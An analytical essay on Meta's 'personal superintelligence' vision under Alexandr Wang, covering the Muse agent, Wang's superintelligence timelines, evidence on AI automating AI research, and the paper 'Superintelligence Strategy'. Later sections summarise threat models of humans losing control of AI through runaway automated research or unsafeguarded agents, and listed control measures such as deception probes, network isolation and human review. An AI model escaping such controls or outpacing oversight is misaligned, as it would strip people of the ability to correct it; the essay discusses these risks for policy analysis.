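# Alexandr Wang and Meta's "personal superintelligence"

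## What Zuckerberg and Wang mean by personal superintelligence

Alexandr Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and leads its AI organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). He and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, describe their goal as "personal superintelligence", meaning a highly capable AI agent that knows one person's life and goals and works for that person. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper Wang co-wrote three months before he joined Meta, defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It warns that a race to build such AI endangers every state and that rivals can be expected to sabotage a bid for dominance, a deterrence idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Meta uses the word "superintelligence" more loosely, and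 much of the difficulty in interpreting Wang is working out which meaning he intends.

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, the son of two physicists. He founded Scale AI in 2016 as a 19-year-old student at MIT, according to Meta's official biography, *Alexandr Wang*. Scale supplied the data that other companies use to train their models. He had earlier wanted to build an AI agent for medical care but gave it up because the timing was wrong, according to Summify's *Alexandr Wang* (2026), a machine-made summary of a talk he gave in July 2026 at the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired him, according to O'Brien's *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025).

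Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed in April 2025, and a Meta executive later told the newsletter Big Technology that the company had by then fallen behind on reasoning and several other techniques. Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice, including Wang. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two spoke by phone for about 44 minutes, and that two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Wang recommended a small team of very good people. Zuckerberg was also ready to rebuild from scratch.

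### The memo and the letter

Zuckerberg sent a memo to staff on 30 June 2025 and published a letter on 30 July, and the two are easy to confuse.

Zuckerberg created MSL in the memo, which Goldman (2025) obtained and reported on in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. He put Meta's existing model, product and research teams under the new organisation, along with a new lab for the next generation of models. He named Wang chief AI officer, gave products and applied research to Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, and listed 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He also described the company's vision as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta made the case for that vision a month later in its public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*.

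Zuckerberg begins the letter by saying that over the previous few months Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was slow but undeniable. He means the beginning of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a repeating loop in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. He gives no example or measurement, but concludes that superintelligence is "now in sight". In the June memo, it was "coming into sight".

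Zuckerberg then asks what people will direct superintelligence towards, which he regards as an open question. Two centuries ago, he writes, nine people in ten farmed to survive. Technology freed most of them from that work, and they spent the gains on science, health, culture and one another. He argues that superintelligence should continue this trend by giving each person a system that helps with whatever that person is trying to do or become. He contrasts this with the aims of unnamed "others in the industry", who he says want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". On his view, people will spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, and glasses that see and hear what the wearer does will become their main computers. Near the end he briefly acknowledges "novel safety concerns"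 and promises care over which models Meta makes open source. In practice, making a model open source means publishing its weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

Giving individuals superintelligence does not by itself prevent the automation Zuckerberg attributes to his rivals. An agent that can do nearly anything its owner wants can do as much for the owner's employer, who may well be paying for it.

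Zuckerberg returned to this a year later in a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He argues that compute, the chips and computing time that AI runs on, will always be finite, so every use of it has an opportunity cost. If people can use it to invent very valuable new things, using it to automate existing jobs will be a waste. This is a real economic argument, but it depends on automation staying expensive relative to the wages it saves. Zuckerberg himself says in the same essay that self-improving AI might get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt.

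### Wang's version

In October 2026 Wang told the podcaster David Senra that he, Friedman and other colleagues had helped write Zuckerberg's memo on personal superintelligence. 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the interview. It is unclear whether Wang meant the memo or the letter. He dates the thinking to June 2025, which fits the memo, but he describes a discussion of how powerful AI could make everyone's life better, which sounds more like the letter.

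He also told Senra about an argument he says he made to Zuckerberg before the Scale deal. People do some things because they want to and others because they have to. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI at roughly human level across most work tasks, would take over much of what people have to do. Meta's apps are already where people pursue their hobbies and keep up with friends and others they care about, which are things they want to do. So Meta stands to gain from the time AI frees up.

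This is a clearer business case than anything in the letter, but it conflicts with the letter's message. For most adults, their largest obligation is their job, so an AI that takes over obligations looks much like the automation Zuckerberg warns against. Wang addresses where people go afterwards but doesn't explain how they will be paid.

Wang's descriptions of personal superintelligence have become more concrete. In September 2025, on the technology show TBPN, he called Meta's smart glasses the "natural delivery mechanism for superintelligence" and predicted that a wearer would "gain 100 IQ points" (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta’s 28-year-old billionaire prodigy*). By February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, he was defining it as "AI that knows you, your goals, your interests" and that helps with whatever you are focused on (Singju Post, 2026, *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit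 (Transcript)*). It might help you follow a plan for diet, exercise and sleep. If you were organizing an event, it would contact venues, arrange the invitations and remind you of things you had not considered.

Wang's definition covers only the word "personal", which means that the AI knows its user. It sets no level of ability for "superintelligence", so a good human secretary with access to your diary would satisfy it.

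His idea of the product changed the same month. Friedman had been using OpenClaw, a personal agent by Peter Steinberger and other contributors, and had let it watch him through cameras at home to check that he drank enough water. Wang gave his own copy access to his email and photos and, at Friedman's suggestion, asked it for a psychological analysis. He told Senra that it felt like three years of therapy in one conversation. Both men wrote memos for Meta's board. In his memo, Wang described the super agent as something like the final form of the consumer product. The team had a prototype within two weeks.

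The first thing Wang adds to the letter is initiative, meaning that the agent keeps working on a job over days and weeks without waiting for the next request. His favourite example is buying tea. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview with him and Zuckerberg, Wang explains that his agent, which he has named Oiler, constantly looks for obscure teas from obscure sellers. Guided by his taste, it finds a vendor and buys some about once a week from a farm in Taiwan or Japan.

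Zuckerberg also said on the same podcast that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents". Wang described the process in his interview with Senra. In early 2026, he said, much of the industry thought coding agents were the only product worth competing over, because Anthropic was doing so well with them. Meta's team instead listed more than a hundred behaviours that an ideal personal agent would need, built an evaluation for each and set a minimum score for release. Many checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) passed around eighty evaluations and failed around twenty. The first to pass them all was a specially trained version of Muse Spark 1.3. The work took seven months and fewer than 200 people.

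This is the best evidence that "personal superintelligence" describes something engineers can work toward. But the qualities Wang stressed to Senra were those of a dependable assistant, one that finishes the task, communicates clearly, and comes back to the user when it needs guidance. He blamed unreliability for the fading enthusiasm for OpenClaw and set out to fix that problem, which was sensible but has little to do with surpassing human thought.

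The largest addition is economic, and the 2025 letter has nothing like it. In May 2026 Wang gave a long interview to the technology podcast Core Memory, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). According to SuanNi's summary, *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, he presented Meta's strategy as a global economy of agents, built on the company's billions of users and its many small businesses. He went further at Y Combinator in July, according to Summify, saying that billions of personal agents would deal with business agents and that the number of businesses on Meta's platforms could rise from 200 million into the billions.

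Such an economy would place Meta on both sides of many sales. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg telling the audience at Meta's September conference that the agent will be free for a huge amount of use, and that Meta expects to profit over time from "a small fee from transactions". Reece welcomes this as an escape from advertising, which rewards a company for holding people's attention. But the fee creates its own conflict, because Meta earns money when Oiler buys the tea and not when Oiler advises Wang that he has enough. An agent that works only for its user would have to be indifferent between the two.

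Much of the rest of Wang's account repeats Zuckerberg's, including the billions of users, the glasses and the emphasis on each person's own goals. His September 2026 post on why he is building the product, which Reece also quotes, is almost entirely about private wishes, such as opening a bakery, eating better or finding "a few more moments of calm". Zuckerberg opened his letter with the premise that AI had begun to improve itself, which was his case for acting now. Wang's descriptions leave that premise out, and his definition in Delhi does not depend on it.

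### Where the product stands

Muse has been the name of Meta's family of models since April 2026, and it is also the name of the agent built on them. The agent became available in the United States on 8 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that it books, buys and negotiates for its user, and that Meta promises to keep the conversations away from advertising. Each user gets their own small virtual computer in Meta's cloud, which keeps running between sessions. Witman reports that people downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks and that it became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store.

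On 12 October Meta followed with Muse Wonder, a pair of models that Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, describes as built for personal and professional agents. The word "professional" is worth noticing, given how firmly Wang had placed the product in private life. Meta calls Muse Wonder its first frontier-class model from MSL. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, is less flattering: in its November 2026 figures Muse Wonder scores 44 on the Intelligence Index, which combines a range of capability tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. (The 44 belongs to the standard version, and not to the stronger Muse Wonder Full.)

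That gap is weak evidence about whether Muse is a good personal agent, because the index does not measure how well a model knows its user or whether it can complete an errand such as getting tea delivered. Reece thought the September product was succeeding with a model that was merely good enough. The gap does matter for superintelligence, which Meta has to build or obtain from someone else before it can put it into everyone's hands. On this index, Meta is well behind the leader.

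### Is it only an assistant?

An obvious criticism is that Meta has given a grand name to a household helper. In Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) described Zuckerberg's August essay as "a more domestic vision of an AI assistant" than the work agents other labs were releasing. Zuckerberg's examples fit that description. His agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and coaches his martial arts between rounds. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* is favorable about Muse, describes it as "essentially OpenClaw for normies", and reports that this was what Zuckerberg had in mind when he set out his vision a year earlier.

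In the August essay, Zuckerberg replies that invention will matter more than errands. He writes that early AI answered questions and did routine work, but that it will soon help people discover drugs, design products and run companies with a handful of staff. As current examples, he says that researchers at Meta are generating new crystal structures for augmented-reality glasses, and that Biohub, the research organisation he supports with his wife, has released biological models that help scientists design drugs.

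These are better evidence of ambition than the recipes, but they come from professional laboratories, and the essay gives no example of anyone making a discovery with a personal agent. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, but that doesn't prove it is building superintelligence, because running ordinary assistants for billions of people would also require enormous data centres. On the evidence so far, the complaint is right about Muse but unproven about the goal. Meta uses one name for both, so the success of a shopping agent can be mistaken for progress towards something far more powerful.

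### Whether spreading it widely keeps people safe

In the August essay, Zuckerberg also sets out a theory of safety that depends on superintelligence in the full sense. He rejects the hope of a single benevolent superintelligence because people's values conflict, so any one system would have to favour some people over others. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests hold each other in check, and that the way to achieve it is to give everyone superintelligence.

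He illustrates it with a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone did, courts would be fairer than they are now. In cybersecurity, he says, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair every system.

The lawyer is a good example because litigation is a contest between two sides, and equal strength cancels out. In security, defenders have to find and fix weaknesses before attackers use them, and equal tools do not guarantee that they will. Zuckerberg partly admits this. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that it can harden critical systems early, which would give defenders a head start rather than equal access. Biology fits the theory worst, because one person's superintelligent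 biologist does not cancel out another's pathogen. Here Zuckerberg relies instead on control of physical materials, faster development of cures, and the fact that such attacks have been rare.

He also draws a conclusion about alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. He argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so if billions do adopt them, Meta will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. This assumes that a widely used product serves its users well, and Meta's own history gives reason to doubt that. Billions of people use its social networks, which Reece, for one, blames for addiction and the erosion of privacy.

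Meta owns the machines, so a person whose agent runs in its cloud can use it only on terms that Meta sets and can change. According to SuanNi's summary of the Core Memory interview, Wang sees AI companies dividing into those with enough compute to train frontier models and those that must build on other companies' models. If most companies end up in the second group, individuals certainly will too.

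Zuckerberg says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and build a private mode in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. People who want more compute will bid for it in an auction designed to keep prices as low as possible and send capacity to the uses people value most. He writes that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models because neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker.

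Free access would spread the benefits, and the private mode, if Meta builds it as described, would remove one source of power over users. But the auction works against the theory, because auctions measure value by what bidders can pay. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects police and armies to beat criminals because more compute lets them draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, the litigant in his courtroom example who bids higher gets the better lawyer, so the two sides are no longer equal, as the example requires. The directors' new power covers which models Meta releases, but the compute still belongs to Meta, which Zuckerberg acknowledges he controls.

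Open weights would shift more power to users than any of this, because a user who has the model can keep running it whatever Meta decides. The user would still need hardware to run it on. In August Zuckerberg promised that Meta would soon resume releasing "some" open source models.

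## When Wang expects superintelligence

Zuckerberg's theory of safety depends on superintelligence in the full sense, so it matters how soon Wang, who is supposed to build it, expects it to arrive. Wang's forecasts are hard to compare because some are about coding and mathematics contests, others are about an economy in which agents do much of the work, and the later ones are mostly about superintelligence.

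### From Scale AI to Meta

On 1 May 2025, six weeks before he left Scale, Wang spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He recalled that around 2015 he and other researchers guessed AI would take thirty, forty or fifty years to beat the best competitive programmers and mathematicians. "But it turns out it was less than a decade," he said in CSIS's transcript, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). His claim was slightly premature, because AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, and a gold medal there doesn't mean beating the best contestants. Still, the early guesses were wrong by decades. That gave Wang good reason to shorten his forecasts, though it is also some reason for others to treat them with care.

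At the same event he urged the US Defense Department to start on AI projects that sounded too ambitious. He said the technology was improving so fast that such ideas would become achievable in "some small number of years". He was talking about military uses of agents and did not say when AI would surpass people in general.

TIME had interviewed him a few weeks earlier, in April, and published the conversation in June as *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI’s Potential and Its ‘Deficiencies’*. Asked for a fringe opinion that would be mainstream in about five years, he chose "the agentic world", in which businesses and governments hand more and more of their economic activity to agents and people manage those agents. He was predicting how widely people will use agents, which could spread that far without being superintelligent. TIME also asked how seriously the US government was taking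 AGI. Wang described officials weighing a slower timeframe against a faster one, but didn't say which he expected.

He then told TIME that models look clever from a distance, but that anyone who uses them for real work finds them deficient, and that "humanity will never cease to find areas in which these models need to improve". This is difficult to reconcile with superintelligence at any date. If AI were vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, people would struggle to find its faults, let alone supply the data to correct them. Yet in a paper he co-wrote the month before the interview, Wang told governments to prepare for that kind of AI.

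At Meta, Wang began to treat superintelligence as the goal. In August 2025 he split MSL into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, and told staff by email that this would "allow us to reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term". Business Insider published the email, and *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Meta did not respond when asked to confirm it. The quoted line gives no date, but "over the long term" suggests that Wang did not expect superintelligence within a year.

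Zuckerberg had come closer to giving a date three weeks earlier. In his July letter he called "the rest of this decade" the period likely to decide which path the technology takes. That is a deadline for choosing what superintelligence is for, but it makes little sense unless he expects superintelligence itself by about 2030 or soon after. In January 2026 he told investors that 2026 would be "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". If Muse counts, Meta delivered it in September. Meta has not delivered superintelligence in the strict sense, so the looser meaning makes the date much earlier.

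In May 2026 Wang told the Core Memory podcast that Meta had lacked conviction that superintelligence was coming, which helps explain what he thought he had been hired to change. The remark doesn't include a date for superintelligence either.

### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang made his strongest statement on 22 November 2026, in an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts the tightest possible limit on how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

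Alpöge released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

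How much of this work the model did matters for Wang's conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's own account. He had the idea of combining two techniques that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to the real setting that resembled it. Claude then "far outpaced" him, taking tens of steps that amazed him. By this account, Claude did most of the hardest work after an expert chose the direction.

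Almost nobody expected it so soon. Forecasts on the site Metaculus put the date in the 2040s as recently as July, and at 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who adds that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That answers the suspicion that AI's earlier successes came on famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

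Wang starts from the difficulty of the problem, writing that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". He concludes that models are now clever enough, and that the remaining limits are specialist know-how, "plumbing" and the need to run experiments (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). "Plumbing" seems to mean the infrastructure that lets a model do a job, such as its connections to tools and data. Wang then applies this reasoning to AI research, where he says models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough" to automate everything. The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports his view that AI could soon become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself, and could then speed up research in biology, weapons and economics faster than people could keep up. He also cites two years of progress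 in coding, cyber capabilities and agents (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*).

This is close to the strict sense of superintelligence, and far from the definition Wang gave in Delhi nine months earlier, which required only that an AI know your goals and interests.

In the passages that Lichtenberg quotes, the only period Wang mentions is the next year, and he applies it to human decisions. He says that how humanity acts in that time "will have great consequence". Zuckerberg's letter also gave a period for deciding, the rest of the decade. Wang's deadline is much closer, but he does not say that superintelligence will exist by November 2027, and "arriving" is vague enough that he could defend it for years.

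The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) made more definite predictions in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, written a week before the Riemann proof. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, "but plausibly as early as next year". Wang's paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans, which is a higher bar, so Patel's dates are, if anything, early for superintelligence in that sense.

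The atomic bomb is an awkward comparison for Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos. Even if he is right that the physics was homework, the Manhattan Project still took about three years and well over 100,000 workers. Most of the money went on know-how, plumbing and experimentation, in the form of plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. Three years is consistent with a short timeline, but the example also shows that the obstacles Wang lists as remaining can be most of the work.

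### From a proof to automated AI research

A computer can check a Lean proof with certainty, and a model can keep trying until the proof passes. Whether success on such proofs carries over to AI research depends on how much of that research can be checked in a similar way.

Yudkowsky thinks a good deal of it is checkable. The methods behind the proof, he argues, should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that includes making better AI. Patel gives the fuller version of the argument. He takes up an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who accepts that AI is starting to automate proofs but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI has already solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million dollars on each, without that ability. (He means OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes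 problem about the equations of fluid flow, which took 88 hours.)

He then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding and value a proof partly for the theory it leads to, whereas AI companies want a training recipe that works and hardly care why. Current models' persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields should therefore be more useful in AI research.

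That seems right about which ideas companies value, but testing an idea in AI research takes far more time and computing power than checking a proof. Researchers have to train a model to see whether a new recipe works, and a recipe that helps a small model may fail on a large one. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments. An AI that did the first half instantly would only double the pace. For the project to go ten times faster, the waiting would also have to shrink to a tenth of the project's original length. Wang lists experimentation as an obstacle, so an AI could be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" and still speed research up only modestly.

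Better thinking might reduce the number of experiments needed. Patel says his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before they did in 2017. If so, a lack of ideas held the field back at least as much as a lack of computing power.

The best evidence on actual pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Patel cites, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under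 1% in February.

This supports Wang, because it shows AI already speeding up the work he says it will take over. But his timeline also needs the speed-up to keep growing. If superintelligence were ten years off at the old pace, doubling the pace would still leave it five years off. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, where a proof in Lean would be expected to predict success. And Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't examine it.

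By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. This is what one would expect if writing code had never been the slow part of the work.

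Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported on 29 November in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two labs may also differ, since a company that uses AI more heavily in research should see the effect first. The 88% figure measures how often people take part and is weak evidence of how fast the whole process moves.

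The broadest doubt concerns work that nobody can check easily. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. AI research includes both kinds of task. Making a training run cheaper is easy to score, but deciding which abilities to pursue, or whether a new model can be trusted, is much harder. Wang's word "all" has to cover the harder-to-score tasks too, and the Riemann proof is weak evidence about them, especially since Alpöge chose the approach.

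Even complete automation inside an AI lab might change the world more slowly than Wang suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Wang's view requires such a milestone to bring sudden change to biology, weapons and economics, but those fields depend on laboratories, factories and institutions that no model can speed up through more reasoning.

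This evidence supports Wang's claim that AI will do a large and growing share of AI research, and the surprise over the Riemann hypothesis is a good reason to distrust long timelines. The evidence for full automation within a year is much weaker. Patel's range of next year to 2030 reflects the uncertainty better than the word "arriving" does.

### What Meta gains from a short timeline

Wang also has a financial reason to think superintelligence is close, or at least to say so. Lichtenberg reports that Meta raised the low end of its 2026 spending guidance at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. That spending and the pay packages Meta has used to recruit researchers are easier to defend to shareholders if superintelligence is near. The essay appeared at the end of a week in which the Nasdaq lost its entire gain for the year.

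His earlier statements fit the suspicion, since his view suited his employer both times. At Scale, which sold data used to correct models' faults, he told TIME that people would never stop finding faults. At Meta, which is spending enormous sums to build superintelligence, he says it is arriving.

But a lot happened in the nineteen months between them, and someone with no stake might have changed their mind as much. Patel, who has no AI lab to finance, says he moved from "the better part of a decade" to his present view in about three months.

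Wang's choice of evidence also counts against a purely commercial reading. He based his case on a success by Anthropic, whose best model is well ahead of Meta's. Someone mainly trying to reassure Meta's investors would have used an example from Meta, and would probably have left out the warning that humanity may lose control, which led to demands for politicians to intervene. The warning partly serves Meta's interest, though, because a company that is behind loses less than its rivals if everyone has to slow down.

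## What "Superintelligence Strategy" implies for a company like Meta

In March 2025, before he ran a frontier laboratory, Wang warned about losing control of AI in a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is addressed to governments and contains fairly little advice for companies, so most of its implications for Meta have to be inferred.

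### Three threats and three responses

"Superintelligence Strategy" begins with rival states. It predicts that a country's economic power will depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, because chips running capable agents can do the work of employees. Superintelligence would also speed up every kind of military invention. It might produce a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure in a single attack, or a way to find the submarines that carry its nuclear deterrent. The paper calls the extreme outcome a "strategic monopoly", in which one state holds complete power over the others.

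Terrorists and small pariah states are a separate danger, since AI could give them skills that only governments have now. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, despite its limited expertise. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a similar group guided by AI could do far worse, especially with an engineered pathogen, which copies itself once it is loose.

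People could also lose control of AI. This could happen gradually, as companies and armies come to depend on AI systems too heavily to switch them off. It could also happen if one person released a capable agent without safeguards, or if automated AI research moved faster than the measures meant to keep it safe.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterring rival states through MAIM. For rogue actors, it proposes nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips and keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Its third heading, competitiveness, covers domestic chip factories, drones, visas for AI scientists and laws to govern agents. The paper has no separate response to loss of control. It relies on deterrence to prevent runaway AI research, on nonproliferation to keep dangerous agents from anyone who might release them, and on legal duties and better forecasting to stop people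 slowly giving up control.

### How MAIM works

If an American project comes close to superintelligence, the Americans could keep control of it and dominate China, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, China included. Whichever is more likely, Beijing has reason to sabotage the project, or threaten to, before the Americans finish. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that accompanied the paper, applies the argument to both sides, with Washington threatening a Chinese project and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin threatening an American one. If each government expects the other to respond this way, neither should try to build superintelligence.

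The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas here the sabotage comes first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compares it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

A rival would probably start by spying on the project, then use insiders or hackers to tamper with the training so that the finished model performed poorly. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the company might never learn about the sabotage. If the tampering failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with a cyberattack and then with missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that it would need to go so far. They also think defence is impractical, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, total spending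 could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a standoff that postpones superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and says that under MAIM, "no one builds superintelligent AI". That overlooks the ending *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, in which states that have grown richer and less hostile develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreement to share the benefits. But even a postponement of unknown length would be a serious problem for Meta, given how much it is spending.

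### Why fast automated research is the main danger

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research and development, which it explicitly distinguishes from AI helping human researchers. This is narrower than the self-improvement Zuckerberg described in his July 2025 letter. The paper describes a population of AIs designing the next generation, whereas older accounts had a single AI rewriting itself.

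"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies of it would, in theory, do the work of a million researchers. The paper assumes that all this labour speeds up progress only tenfold, which leaves plenty of room for slow experiments and other bottlenecks. That would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

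Controlling such a process is harder than controlling one model. Safeguards for current systems are only partly reliable, and each generation would need new ones. Researchers normally find faults by testing, but they can't test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking the disaster they want to prevent. If people start a "full-throttle" recursion with today's safeguards, Hendrycks and colleagues write, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

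"Superintelligence Strategy" calls a recursion project "currently ill-advised" but lists ways to reduce the risk. Developers could limit the AIs' hacking skills and train them to be honest and defer to people. They could also cut the AIs off from outside networks, probe them for deception and have them check one another's code. As a last resort, people would review the work, although this would limit the research to human speed.

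The last measure removes much of the reason for automating research, so a competitor in a hurry would be tempted to drop it. To show how far standards could fall, "Superintelligence Strategy" cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept a risk of no more than three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage. A 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

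### The strategies they reject

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects three other proposals before making its own. The first is a hands-off policy, with no required testing, no export controls on chips and continued open release of advanced American models. The paper calls this neither credible nor coherent as national security policy. The second is a voluntary moratorium once AI shows dangerous abilities, which the paper predicts would fail because militaries want those same abilities and no government could verify that the others had stopped. The third is a government-led Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which the paper rejects because satellites could easily spot it and China would have every reason to attack it.

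Meta's plan doesn't match any of these strategies. Zuckerberg has offered the government early access to unfinished models, so he is not asking to be left entirely alone, and he wants the opposite of a monopoly. But his plan shares a weakness with each of the two more permissive strategies. It counts on wide access to make people safer, as the hands-off policy does, and it involves building superintelligence in large American data centres that a rival can see, as the Manhattan Project does.

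### Where the paper conflicts with Meta's plan

A private project is no safer from sabotage than a public one. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way with corporate money, and a government that fears American superintelligence has little reason to care who owns it. Meta's peaceful purpose wouldn't help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American promises about how the US would use superintelligence would not reassure Russia. Meta could promise to share the benefits with everyone, Russians included, but the machines would still be under its control and subject to American law. Sharing the benefits also wouldn't reduce the risk that Meta loses control of the machines, which is the other half of the MAIM argument.

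The US government might also restrict Meta's research to protect the country from sabotage, even if no one has attacked a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat of sabotage could lead countries "to self-police and avoid provocative AI development".

The promise of superintelligence for billions of people conflicts with the paper's rule for when to spread a technology. Hendrycks and colleagues favour spreading it widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it helps attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They would restrict AI that can design pathogens, because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They would also restrict AI that can attack critical infrastructure, because power and water companies often can't repair their software for years, either because the systems must keep running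 or because the developer has gone out of business. Zuckerberg's claim that people with superintelligent hackers would repair every system is therefore plausible for a web browser, which gets frequent updates, but much less so for a water plant.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes letting verified virologists use abilities that the public cannot. Meta could do the same with Muse and still serve billions of people. But then most people would have a restricted version, and Zuckerberg's balance of power depends on everyone having the full one.

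Open weights make such restrictions impossible to enforce. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can strip out its safeguards or train it further on dangerous material, and the company can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Outsiders may also improve it beyond what the company tested. "Superintelligence Strategy" accepts that open models have benefits, including for safety research, so it doesn't oppose every release. It says publishing a model that can create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible, and it proposes an international ban on releasing any model that matches the abilities of an expert virologist.

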